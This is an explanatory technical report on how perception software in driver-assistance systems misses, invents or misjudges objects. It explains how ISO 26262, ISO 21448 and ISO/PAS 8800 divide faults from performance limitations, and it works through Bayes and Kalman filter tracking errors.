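# Object-recognition failures in driver-assistance systems: Bayesian estimators, neural networks and performance limitations

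## Object recognition in driver assistance, faults and performance limitations

A driver-assistance system warns, brakes or steers while a human driver remains responsible for driving. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has done too little to avoid it. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane.

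These functions depend on software that works out from sensor data what is on the road. The software can miss a real object, report one that is not there, or misjudge an object's position, speed or type. Such errors occur even when no part is broken and the software does exactly what its developers specified. Automotive safety engineers call the underlying shortcoming a performance limitation and treat it separately from a fault, such as a failed sensor or a programming mistake.

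### What the driver remains responsible for

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering for a sustained period, so adaptive cruise control on its own is Level 1. A Level 2 system controls both at once, typically by combining adaptive cruise control with lane centring.

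Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 changes who works the controls, but the driver must still watch the road. In the scale reproduced in ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), a standard on hazards that arise without any fault, the driver at both levels must detect and respond to objects and events, and take over when the system reaches its limits. Detection passes to the system only at Level 3. According to SAE Update's public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), drivers at Levels 1 and 2 are driving even with their feet off the pedals, and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety.

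The system's design determines the driver's role, whatever the driver actually does. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), someone who stops monitoring the road with Level 1 adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The same document excludes emergency braking from driving automation because it intervenes for a moment and does not drive on a sustained basis, although ISO 21448 does cover emergency braking.

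### From sensor to brake

A car travelling at 50 km/h at night towards a stopped car in its lane covers about 13.9 metres every second. If its brakes slow it at 8 metres per second squared, a fair figure for a dry road, it needs about 12 metres to stop. Braking that takes full effect less than about 0.9 seconds before the car would hit can therefore make the collision less severe but cannot prevent it. The sensor data have to pass through several stages of processing before then.

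A camera produces a flat image that shows shape and texture in detail. A single camera does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from assumptions, such as a level road surface, that are often wrong. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance accurately at almost any range, but it resolves angles poorly and shows only a vague outline of an object. Lidar does the same with laser light and shows sharper outlines, but neither sensor records texture. Darkness reduces contrast in the camera image but leaves radar and lidar largely unaffected, which is one reason manufacturers combine sensors.

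The camera's **detector** is a neural network (a program that has learned from labelled examples). For each image, it outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other detectors use radar or lidar data. For the stopped car, the camera's detector might output a box around the rear of the vehicle, the label "car" and a score of 0.8.

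A single image provides little evidence, so a tracker links detections over time into a track, the running record of one presumed object. The tracker is usually a Bayesian estimator, an algorithm that maintains a probability distribution over the object's position and speed. For each new measurement, it predicts where the object should be, compares the prediction with the measurement, and corrects the estimate.

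Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors. For example, radar can supply the distance to a stopped car while the camera supplies its class and its position across the lane. Some designs fuse the raw measurements and then track objects, while others track objects with each sensor separately and then fuse the tracks.

The software picks out the detected objects in the car's path, estimates the time before a collision and decides whether to brake. Designers require a very high probability that the obstacle is real for hard emergency braking, because braking unnecessarily on a busy road is also dangerous.

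A detector error does not always make the vehicle behave hazardously. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar detectors, restricts its results because tracking, fusion and motion planning lie between the detector and any hazardous behaviour. A tracker can retain a stopped car through an image in which the detector missed it. Later stages can also discard a correct detection. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of ISO 21448, describes an algorithm that detects a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian and then rejects the object because no pedestrian should be moving that fast, although each step looks sensible on its own.

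### Where an object is, whether it exists and what it is

Engineers divide the uncertainty in this process into three kinds. The first, state uncertainty, concerns physical quantities such as an object's position, speed and size. It comes from measurement error, and a Bayesian estimator expresses it as the spread of a probability distribution. The estimator might place the stopped car 40 metres away, give or take one metre, with a speed close to zero. An error of a few metres would change when the system brakes. An error in speed could be worse, because the system would not brake at all if the car seemed to be pulling away.

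Existence uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a track corresponds to a real object. An existence probability of 90 per cent means there is a 90 per cent chance that a real object produced the track's measurements and pattern of motion. Having no track for a real object, such as a stopped car, is called a miss, while a track that corresponds to no real object is called a false detection or ghost.

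The remaining kind, class uncertainty, is doubt about what the object is. Driver assistance often needs only a coarse division into pedestrians, cyclists, cars and larger vehicles. The class still affects the other estimates, because the tracker's predictions depend on a model of motion, and a pedestrian and a motorcyclist can move in very different ways. A classifier's confidence score also has a weaker meaning than the estimator's probabilities, because it need not match how often the classifier is right. Of all the objects that score 0.8, the classifier may get well over or well under 80 per cent right.

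A system can do well on one of the three and badly on another. Radar may measure the distance to an object to within a fraction of a metre without showing whether the object is a stopped car, a metal drain cover or a bridge over the road. The 2019 ISO document lists limitations that a designer should expect, and most of them fit these categories. Incorrect measurements and incorrect estimates of motion are errors of state, misdetections and ghosts are errors of existence, and incorrect classifications are errors of class. ISO singles out cases in which a subsystem reports a wrong value with high confidence. A design can ignore low-confidence values, but it cannot filter out confident mistakes as easily.

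### A failed camera and a working one

Suppose a circuit breaks on the approach to the stopped car, so the camera fails and images stop arriving. The control unit can detect this quickly, because an image normally arrives every few hundredths of a second. It can then switch off the assistance and show a warning, leaving the driving to the driver, or continue with radar alone if the design allows it.

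Suppose the camera delivers its images on time and the processor runs the network without error, but a stopped car ahead is dark, unlit and at an angle across the lane. Few of the training examples looked like that, and the network does not detect the car. The control unit's self-checks find no fault. The list of objects ahead is empty, as it would be on a clear road, so the system does not brake or warn the driver.

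Some sensor problems do not fit clearly under one standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of problems in outward-looking sensors, assigns lost light sensitivity in the detector hardware and firmware crashes mainly to the standard for faults, and scattering by airborne droplets or dust to the standard for performance limitations. But a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside belongs partly to both, and a sensor that slips out of alignment with age may fall under either, depending on the safety analysis.

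### The terms in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

ISO 26262, the standard for faults, covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It sets requirements for avoiding and controlling both random hardware failures and systematic failures, which stem from errors in design or production. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". An element is a piece of hardware or software, and an item is the system that carries out a function in the vehicle. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. On a strict reading, the working camera that missed the stopped car has not failed. The standard is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, so it covers performance limitations poorly.

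ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a fault. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a wrong or incomplete requirement. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control whose specified following distance leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as a sensor's perception range. A shortcoming of either kind counts as an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour, or to an inability to prevent or handle foreseeable misuse. Until analysts have established that link, they call the shortcoming a "potential" insufficiency.

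The 2019 document used the term "performance limitation" where the 2022 standard uses "performance insufficiency". The older definition was also looser, covering any insufficiency in implementing the intended function without mentioning hazardous behaviour. Engineers still use the older phrase, and the sensor taxonomy of 2026 uses it when referring to the 2022 standard. The wording may change again, since ISO began work on a draft of the next edition in July 2026.

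A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates an insufficiency, setting off a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. (The 2019 text called it a triggering event.) *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view. A slower car ahead on a curve activates this limitation, and the radar detects the car late. In scenarios that do not activate the limitation, the system works as intended.

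Hazardous behaviour is assessed for the whole vehicle. A missing entry in a list of objects can cause harm only if it affects what the vehicle does, for example if the vehicle doesn't brake for a stopped car.

### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 arranges these terms in a chain of cause and effect. The table traces this chain for the stopped car and for an example from the standard, in which an emergency braking system on a motorway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The standard's example ends with the braking, and this report adds the later links.

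| Link | Missed stopped car | Road sign mistaken for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Darkness, and an unlit car at an unusual angle | Circumstances that make the sign resemble a vehicle |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector finds too few such cars | The classifier confuses signs with vehicles |
| Output insufficiency | No detection of the car | A vehicle in the output that does not exist |
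| Hazardous behaviour | No braking | Hard braking on a clear road |
| Hazard | Possible collision with the car ahead | Possible collision from behind |
| Conditions that allow harm | The stopped car blocks the lane | Another vehicle follows closely |
| Lack of control | The driver does not brake or swerve in time | The following driver does not react in time |
| Harm | Injury in the collision | Injury in the collision |

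Whether an output insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour depends on the rest of the processing chain. If the detector's miss alone keeps the car from braking, ISO speaks of a single-point functional insufficiency. If the car can also brake on radar alone, the camera's miss is hazardous only when the radar also falls short, and the insufficiency is then a multiple-point one. The radar gives less protection if the same condition can make both sensors miss the object.

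Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, sort the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect what the system senses and whether they affect the outcome of a wrong reaction. The stopped car affects both, because the detector misses it and the moving car hits it. Its colour can affect the camera image but not the consequences of failing to brake. The grip of the road surface affects whether the moving car can stop in time, but the camera does not register it.

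Their other refinement concerns time, which they find missing from ISO's basic model. One missed detection may briefly interrupt the braking, but harder braking afterwards can make up for it unless the miss persists throughout the approach. In the 50 km/h example, with a camera taking 30 images a second, the car travels less than half a metre during one missed image. It travels almost 14 metres during a full second of misses, which is more than its whole braking distance. The error rate for single images is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how the errors cluster.

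Hazardous behaviour does not always lead to harm, because the car in front may drive off or the driver may brake. Level 1 and 2 systems rely on the driver to do so, and ISO 21448 therefore also covers foreseeable misuse. Using a motorway function in a town, where it does not react to a stop sign, is direct misuse and can itself be a triggering condition. Falling asleep while using a Level 2 system is indirect misuse, which does not contribute to the detector's miss but leaves nobody alert to correct it. Some cars have a camera that monitors the driver's attention, which has its own performance limitations. In ISO's worked example, harm requires an inattentive driver, one condition that defeats the outward-facing sensing, and another that defeats the driver monitoring.

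## Why standards for design faults do not capture these failures

ISO 26262, the standard for faults, appeared in 2011, more than ten years before ISO 21448. Its method lets an assessor trace a piece of software back to the injury it is supposed to prevent. This works as long as someone can specify what each component should do, but nobody can fully specify that for a detector that learned from examples.

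### From a hazard to a piece of code

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list the dangerous things a vehicle might do if a system malfunctioned and rate each one on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and rates how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avert the harm, to C3, where they can hardly avert it.

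Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the strictest. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table for this step, which amounts to adding the three numbers. If none of them is zero, a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM (quality management), which means the developer's normal quality processes are enough and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements. Some kinds of unintended braking are rated ASIL C.

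Each hazardous event leads to a safety goal, for example that an emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. Engineers refine the goal into functional requirements for what the system does, then technical requirements for how it does it, and finally separate requirements for hardware and software. These requirements inherit the ASIL of the goal. The process is usually drawn as a V. The left arm runs down from goals to code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of single modules, the integrated system and the whole vehicle. At every level, engineers verify the result against the level above, which it may add detail to but not contradict.

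The ASIL also determines how strictly developers must work. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in the standard, from coding rules to types of test, and the standard recommends each more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. The premise is that sufficiently careful development reduces the risk from software errors to an acceptable level, and the methods do not centre on measuring how often the finished software goes wrong. ISO 26262 requires numerical failure rates only for hardware, where parts break at random.

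### An obstacle defined by examples

In 2012 Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch applied this chain to driver assistance in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* and found a gap in it. They start from the goal of preventing unintended emergency braking. "Unintended" is too vague to test, so engineers have to make it more precise. An obvious refinement is that the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. This already contains an assumption about the world, namely that braking without an obstacle is what "unintended" means.

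The next level down must define an obstacle in terms that software can handle. It might be an object of a certain kind on a certain path, and below that a pattern of edges in a camera image. Engineers cannot list every arrangement of pixels that a stopped car can produce in different light and from different angles, so they collect and label recordings instead. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving contain only a tiny part of all possible situations, and nothing specifies the right answer for the rest.

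The higher-level software requirements concern braking and obstacles. The lower-level ones describe a general-purpose tool, such as a network with a given number of layers and a procedure for training it, and would be much the same for a network that sorts fruit. Only the labelled recordings connect the two levels. The software becomes specific to braking only when developers train it, after they have written most of it.

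Verification cannot close this gap either. Rules on code coverage require developers to test every part of the program, including each untrained neuron, and Spanfelner and colleagues agree that somebody must show "that neurons behave like neurons". But such a test would give the same result for a network that recognises every stopped car and for one that recognises none. The safety goal depends on the combination of weights that training produces, and the only acceptance criteria for those weights are the labelled examples. A detector can therefore pass every module test, classify every labelled image correctly and still miss an unlit car at an unusual angle.

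### The airbag and the pothole

Spanfelner and colleagues use the term "deductive model" for the assumptions that link one level of the V to the next. They describe three ways such a model can be insufficient, one of which is much older than neural networks.

An **oversimplified** model leaves out something that matters. Airbag designers commonly treat an accident as an acceleration above a certain threshold in a certain direction. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced such an acceleration, and the software set off the airbag, as its specification required. According to the paper, this led to an accident.

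More checking of the code would not have helped. Let *x* be a real situation, *c(x)* the sensor reading it produces, and *g* the rule that turns readings into actions, so that the car does *g(c(x))*. If a crash *x* and a pothole *y* give the same reading, so that *c(x)* = *c(y)*, the car does the same thing in both cases, whatever rule the designers choose. Verification only compares *g* with its specification, taking *c* as given.

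Engineers have accepted this for decades because crashes and harmless jolts overlap only in a narrow band of accelerations. The model is complete before development starts, so they can study the overlap in advance and set a sensible threshold within it.

A probabilistic model is a special case of an oversimplified one. When the available sensors cannot distinguish two situations, designers add indicators that raise confidence but do not give certainty, such as the existence probability that a tracker computes for each object. Manufacturers have enough data on component failures to trust a hardware failure rate, but Spanfelner and colleagues knew of no commonly accepted data for judging the probabilities a function uses to assess traffic situations.

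An **underspecified** model consists of samples plus some way of generalising from them, and object recognition is the main example here. Fitting a straight line to points from a sine curve shows the danger. The line *y* = *x* stays within 2 per cent of *y* = sin *x* up to *x* = 0.3, but at *x* = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 0.14. No choice of slope would fix this, because a straight line is the wrong family of functions, which can't be detected from samples near zero. Today's networks are flexible enough to fit a sine curve, but they have the same difficulty wherever there are no samples, since many different functions agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

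Of these problems, underspecification is the most serious for ISO 26262. Engineers can estimate the effect of an oversimplification beforehand, but they cannot judge an underspecified model, even in theory, until training has filled in the unspecified parts. By then they have already chosen the type of model and built large parts of the system.

Better sensors would prevent only some of these failures. The paper describes a radar-only emergency brake that mistakes drink cans or drain covers for cars because the radar does not measure height. A camera might tell them apart. But developers also test emergency brakes with dummy cars, which are built to look like real vehicles to the sensors and to cause no damage when hit. If a system brakes for one of these, its assessment of the danger is wrong however good its sensors are. The system also has to predict whether a collision can be avoided.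 If it relied on physical limits alone, it could not establish that a collision was unavoidable until a few tenths of a second before impact, so a useful brake has to rely on assumptions about how drivers react and how well their tyres grip.

Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that some errors will remain and that developers should treat them quantitatively, much as they treat hardware failures. Developers would identify the conditions that degrade recognition, test combinations of them, estimate how often the system violates the safety goal and compare the result with an accepted rate. Bosch sells such systems and had an interest in a route to approval that tolerates some errors, but it is hard to see an alternative for a component that will always make some.

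### Machine learning under ISO 26262

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) of the University of Waterloo examine which parts of the standard machine learning disrupts. They agree that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only the cases it contains, while a specification covers infinitely many in a few words. Training cannot replace verification either, because a trained model matches its training data by construction, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow.

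They also assessed the standard's individual techniques. Of 75 software techniques in the first edition, 34 apply to single units of software, and about 40 per cent of those have no meaning for a trained model. One forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a neural network. Other techniques carry over unchanged, such as fault injection, which engineers can do by cutting links in the network or altering weights at random. A third group needs adapting. In a walk-through, for example, reviewers go through the code step by step, but people cannot read a trained network that way. The highly recommended techniques that carry over directly mostly belong to the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

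The 40 per cent figure overstates the problem in part, because losing a rule about variable names matters little when a set of trained weights cannot contain the mistake it prevents. The figure also understates the problem, because a test that still formally applies may need a correct answer to compare with, and many inputs have none.

Salay and Czarnecki's later report estimates the loss more accurately by treating two obstacles separately and weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If there is no specification but people can understand the implementation, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, nearly all the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. A neural detector has both problems. Since everyone knows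 what a pedestrian looks like, a reader could spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without a specification, but only if the logic were readable.

The Waterloo researchers were more hopeful than the group from TÜV SÜD and Bosch about how much developers can specify. "Identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement at a high level, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can also write requirements for the data, check the data against those requirements, and filter out false detections with partial rules, such as a rule that no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall.

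A complete rule for recognising a category like "pedestrian" may not exist. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people learn such categories partly from examples, so a component that uses human categories may need examples too. They therefore proposed relaxing the demand for a complete specification where perception is involved. At high ASILs, they doubted that more training data alone would lower the error rate enough, and they wanted redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement would reveal a possible error.

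### Are performance limitations just systematic faults?

ISO 26262 already covers systematic failures, so one might object that no new category is needed. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a chip maker's glossary, describes these as failures with a deterministic cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or something similar. The missed car seems to fit this description. Given the same images, the same network will normally miss the car again, and engineers have to change the design to fix the problem, perhaps by retraining the network with more unlit cars. Tracing the failure to a bad specification would not exclude it either, since Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software vendor's guide to the standard's terms, lists an incorrect specification among the sources of failure.

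Spanfelner and colleagues partly agree. They see no error from the software designer's perspective, because any implementation that handles the sample data correctly is correct. But they do see a systematic error with respect to the safety goal, because the developers chose an unsuitable model or too little data.

ISO 26262 expects developers to avoid systematic faults or to find and remove them, but they cannot do this with every car a detector misses. If the requirement is "detect every car", every detector ever built is faulty on release, and developers cannot remove the fault because any setting that avoids all misses will produce false detections. If the requirement is "detect 99.9 per cent of cars", a detector that meets it can still miss one car in a thousand, and those misses are not faults, even though they affect passengers in the same way. In both cases engineers need to know how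 often the errors occur, under what conditions, and whether the vehicle can tolerate them. ISO 26262 gives no guidance on that for software.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without an ISO 26262 fault, including those caused by insufficient specifications. It therefore covers the missed car even if someone objects that the miss is only a specification problem. This settles which standard applies, but it does not refute the objection, because ISO could have drawn the boundary elsewhere.

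The objection is strongest for the training data. If a contractor labels a hundred parked lorries as buildings, that is an ordinary mistake that someone can find and correct. Salay and colleagues count defects in the training set, the network's structure and the learning algorithm as faults. They add that all such faults have the same effect, a higher error rate, so an engineer looking at a single missed car often could not tell whether a labelling mistake or a shortage of examples caused the error.

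### What happened to the warning of 2012

Spanfelner and colleagues argued that the second edition of ISO 26262, rather than a separate standard, should cover insufficiencies. They pointed out that almost every function has some, so a standard that consistently excluded them would also have to exclude the airbag and electronic stability control, and would become "largely useless and inapplicable".

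ISO instead put performance limitations into ISO 21448. ISO 26262 is still based on the premise that the nominal performance of the system is acceptably safe, according to *Driving safety forward*, a guide from the British standards body BSI. The predicted collapse did not follow, and car makers still use ISO 26262 for airbags and stability control. ISO does not intend ISO 21448 for existing functions with well-established and well-trusted methods of design and testing, and it names airbags and stability control as examples. So if the airbag's software and hardware worked as specified in the pothole case, neither standard clearly covers what happened. Engineers fill this gap with their long experience of airbags, which is reasonable for a sensor that measures acceleration, but they have much less experience with neural detectors.

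### A component with no integrity level

Dividing the subject between two standards also creates a risk that a team will read "QM" in the ISO 26262 analysis and conclude that a component has no bearing on safety. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, describe this as a common misunderstanding and construct a case against it.

One example is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software must confirm that the car is on a motorway before the system offers the function. The hazard analysis covers unintended activation on a road close to a motorway, which could lead to a sideways collision with another vehicle. It rates this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so the result is QM. The stated justification is that the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe.

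The paper then analyses the same function under ISO 21448. The car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs beside one. The software places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The system computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Severity and controllability are again S2 and C2. Because both are above zero, ISO 21448 requires a closer assessment of the remaining risk. Exposure, which helped to keep the ISO 26262 rating low, does not exempt the hazard at this stage. Even an event rated S1 and C1, which gets QM under ISO 26262 at the highest exposure, would need this closer assessment under ISO 21448.

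The case study does not measure the remaining risk but assumes that it exceeds what is acceptable. From that assumption it derives a requirement for diverse sensing, and eventually for a combination of satellite positioning, camera and radar to confirm where the car is. The QM rating is also open to question, because the driver is the main safeguard, yet the function encourages the driver to let go of the wheel. If the analysts had rated controllability C3 for that reason, the sum would have been 7 and the rating ASIL A. Even a higher ASIL would not have addressed this failure, because it would have brought stricter protection against malfunctions, and nothing in the example malfunctions.

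### How three documents now divide the ground

ISO 21448 did not fully cover software development. Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2018 that the draft standard dealt with performance limitations in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests but had no equivalent of ISO 26262's detailed requirements for software development. In December 2024, ISO published a third document that addresses this gap for AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard.

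ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both kinds of cause. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Developers can derive safety requirements from its model of how insufficiencies arise in AI systems. It also covers datasets, from their requirements to their maintenance. An annex analyses where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning, which the Waterloo researchers had studied earlier.

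| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | Nominal performance | A broken circuit stops the camera |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functional insufficiencies, including foreseeable misuse | Faults under ISO 26262; established functions such as airbags | A working camera system misses an unlit car |
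| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI elements, whether from faults or insufficiencies | Hazard analysis, which it leaves to the other standards | The training data contain too few unlit cars, or a memory error alters the network's weights |

The scopes of the two standards do not quite match the field of driver assistance. An engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because its function does not require interpreting the surrounding traffic. ISO 21448 can also cover a radar tracker that uses no AI and is therefore outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800.

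ISO/PAS 8800 contains few detailed requirements on the product because, according to ISO, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly. Developers instead have to build a project-specific argument, supported by evidence, that the AI element is safe enough. This is a sensible response to the gap Spanfelner and colleagues found, since a specification made of examples cannot stand alone and an argument can include measured error rates. It also leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

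### Revisions under way in December 2026

All three documents are under revision, and the division between faults and insufficiencies seems likely to remain. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current while ISO works on the draft it began in July. The draft's published scope still excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, as well as airbags and stability control.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and has since abandoned a plan to reissue it as a two-part specification. In October, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts are to refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. Both projects are at the earliest stage, so developers will be working with the 2024 document for some time.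 A separate project, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, started in June.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is furthest along. Until it appears, the second edition applies, and its part on software, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), passed its last review in 2024. The testing company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would adapt that part to machine learning and would not appear before 2027. The timing looks about right, since national standards bodies began a twelve-week vote on the draft on 14 October 2026, which runs into January 2027. The scope of the draft's guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, still excludes the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems.

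## Errors in estimating where an object is and how it moves

A conventional tracker has no learned weights, so engineers can write down all its equations and check the code against them. Its errors come mainly from what the equations leave out. In the terms Spanfelner and colleagues applied to the airbag, a tracker is an oversimplified model. It represents a car that may brake, turn or pass behind a lorry as a point that moves according to a short formula, plus some random error. The calculation is exact as long as the formula and a few statistical assumptions hold, and the type of error depends on which of them fails.

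### Prediction and correction

The Bayes filter is the general method behind such trackers. At time step *k*, let *x*ₖ be the object's state, here its position and speed, *z*ₖ the measurement, and *Z*ₖ all the measurements through step *k*. Each step starts from *p*(*x*ₖ₋₁ | *Z*ₖ₋₁), the distribution over the previous state given the measurements through step *k* − 1.

The filter first predicts. A motion model, *p*(*x*ₖ | *x*ₖ₋₁), gives the probability of each new state for each possible old one. The filter weights every old state by its probability and adds up the results:

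*p*(*x*ₖ | *Z*ₖ₋₁) = ∫ *p*(*x*ₖ | *x*ₖ₋₁) *p*(*x*ₖ₋₁ | *Z*ₖ₋₁) d*x*ₖ₋₁

This step assumes that the old state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future. If the state holds only position and speed, the assumption fails for a car that has been slowing steadily for two seconds, because the earlier slowing makes further slowing more likely.

The filter then corrects the prediction using Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood, *p*(*z*ₖ | *x*ₖ), which is how probable the measurement would be if the object were in that state:

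*p*(*x*ₖ | *Z*ₖ) = *p*(*z*ₖ | *x*ₖ) *p*(*x*ₖ | *Z*ₖ₋₁) / *p*(*z*ₖ | *Z*ₖ₋₁)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the prediction gives a 70 per cent chance that a car is 40 metres away and a 30 per cent chance that it is 41 metres away, and the new measurement is twice as likely if the car is at 41 metres. Weighting the probabilities by these relative likelihoods gives 0.7 and 0.6, and dividing by their sum, 1.3, gives updated probabilities of about 54 and 46 per cent.

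### The Kalman filter

In general the integral has no simple solution. The Kalman filter solves it exactly when the motion and measurement models are linear and all errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The filter then needs to store only a mean and a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each quantity is and how the errors vary together. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (Chen, Biggie and colleagues, 2023) gives the following steps, shown here without the term for known control inputs.

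| Step | Equation |
|---|---|
| Predict the state | *x̂*⁻ = *F x̂* |
| Predict its uncertainty | *P*⁻ = *F P F*ᵀ + *Q* |
| Compare with the measurement | *ν* = *z* − *H x̂*⁻ |
| Work out how large the difference should be | *S* = *H P*⁻ *H*ᵀ + *R* |
| Compute the gain | *K* = *P*⁻ *H*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ |
| Correct the state | *x̂* = *x̂*⁻ + *K ν* |
| Correct its uncertainty | *P* = *P*⁻ − *K S K*ᵀ |

Here *x̂* is the estimated state and *P* its covariance, and a raised minus sign marks values predicted before the measurement arrives. The matrix *F* is the motion model. For constant speed, it adds speed times elapsed time to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. *Q*, the process noise, allows for departures from that model. *H* selects the part of the state that the sensor measures, and *R* is the covariance of the measurement errors. The innovation *ν* is the measurement *z* minus its predicted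 value, and *S* is the innovation's expected covariance. The gain *K* determines how far the innovation moves the estimate. The superscripts ᵀ and ⁻¹ denote the transpose and inverse of a matrix.

When the filter estimates a single quantity, the matrices are ordinary numbers. Suppose the filter predicts that a car is 40 metres away with a variance of 1, and a sensor with an error variance of 0.25 measures 39 metres. Then *S* is 1.25 and *K* is 0.8, so the estimate moves 80 per cent of the way to the measurement, to 39.2 metres, and its variance falls to 0.2.

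That variance would have fallen to 0.2 even if the sensor had measured 30 metres instead of 39, because its calculation does not use the measured value. In a linear Kalman filter, the reported uncertainty depends on the settings *F*, *H*, *Q* and *R* and on when measurements arrive, but not on how well the measurements agree with the predictions. A filter with wrong settings can therefore be several metres off and still report a small uncertainty.

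*Statistical modelling of algorithms for signal processing* (Stellet, 2016), a thesis on driver assistance written at Bosch, explains that no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than the Kalman filter when the filter's assumptions hold. Some error always remains, and the Cramér–Rao bound gives the smallest error covariance possible with a given sensor and motion model. Engineers can use this bound to rule out an inadequate sensor before building anything. Real sensor measurements are often nonlinear functions of an object's position, as are the distance and angle measured by a radar. The extended Kalman filter approximates these functions as linear around the current estimate, so it is not guaranteed to be optimal.

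The guarantee holds only if the motion model is correct, *Q* and *R* match the real errors, errors at different times are independent, and every measurement comes from the object whose track it updates.

### A braking car and a constant-speed model

Suppose the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² while the filter assumes constant speed. If the sensor takes 20 measurements a second, the car loses 0.3 m/s between measurements. The filter lowers its speed estimate only in response to an innovation, the difference between the measured and predicted positions. If each metre of innovation changes the speed estimate by 1 m/s, the innovation must grow to 0.3 metres before the estimate falls as fast as the car's speed. With a gain of 0.3 for position, the filter then puts the car about 0.2 metres too far ahead and overestimates its speed by about 1.65 m/s for as long as the braking lasts, and both errors make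 the situation look less urgent than it is.

This error is called lag. Raising *Q* reduces it by raising the gain, but the filter then follows random measurement errors more closely, which makes the speed estimate jumpy.

A gap in the measurements increases the error. If the speed estimate is correct when braking at 6 m/s² starts, but no measurement arrives for the next half second, the predicted position is then off by ½ × 6 × 0.5² = 0.75 metres and the speed by 3 m/s.

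The tracker may reject the next measurement even though it is correct. Trackers use an **acceptance gate** to filter out stray reflections and other vehicles, admitting only measurements close enough to the prediction. How close they must be depends on *S*. If the innovation's standard deviation (the square root of *S*) is 0.2 metres and the gate extends three standard deviations, it admits measurements up to 0.6 metres either side of the prediction and rejects the correct one, which is 0.75 metres away.

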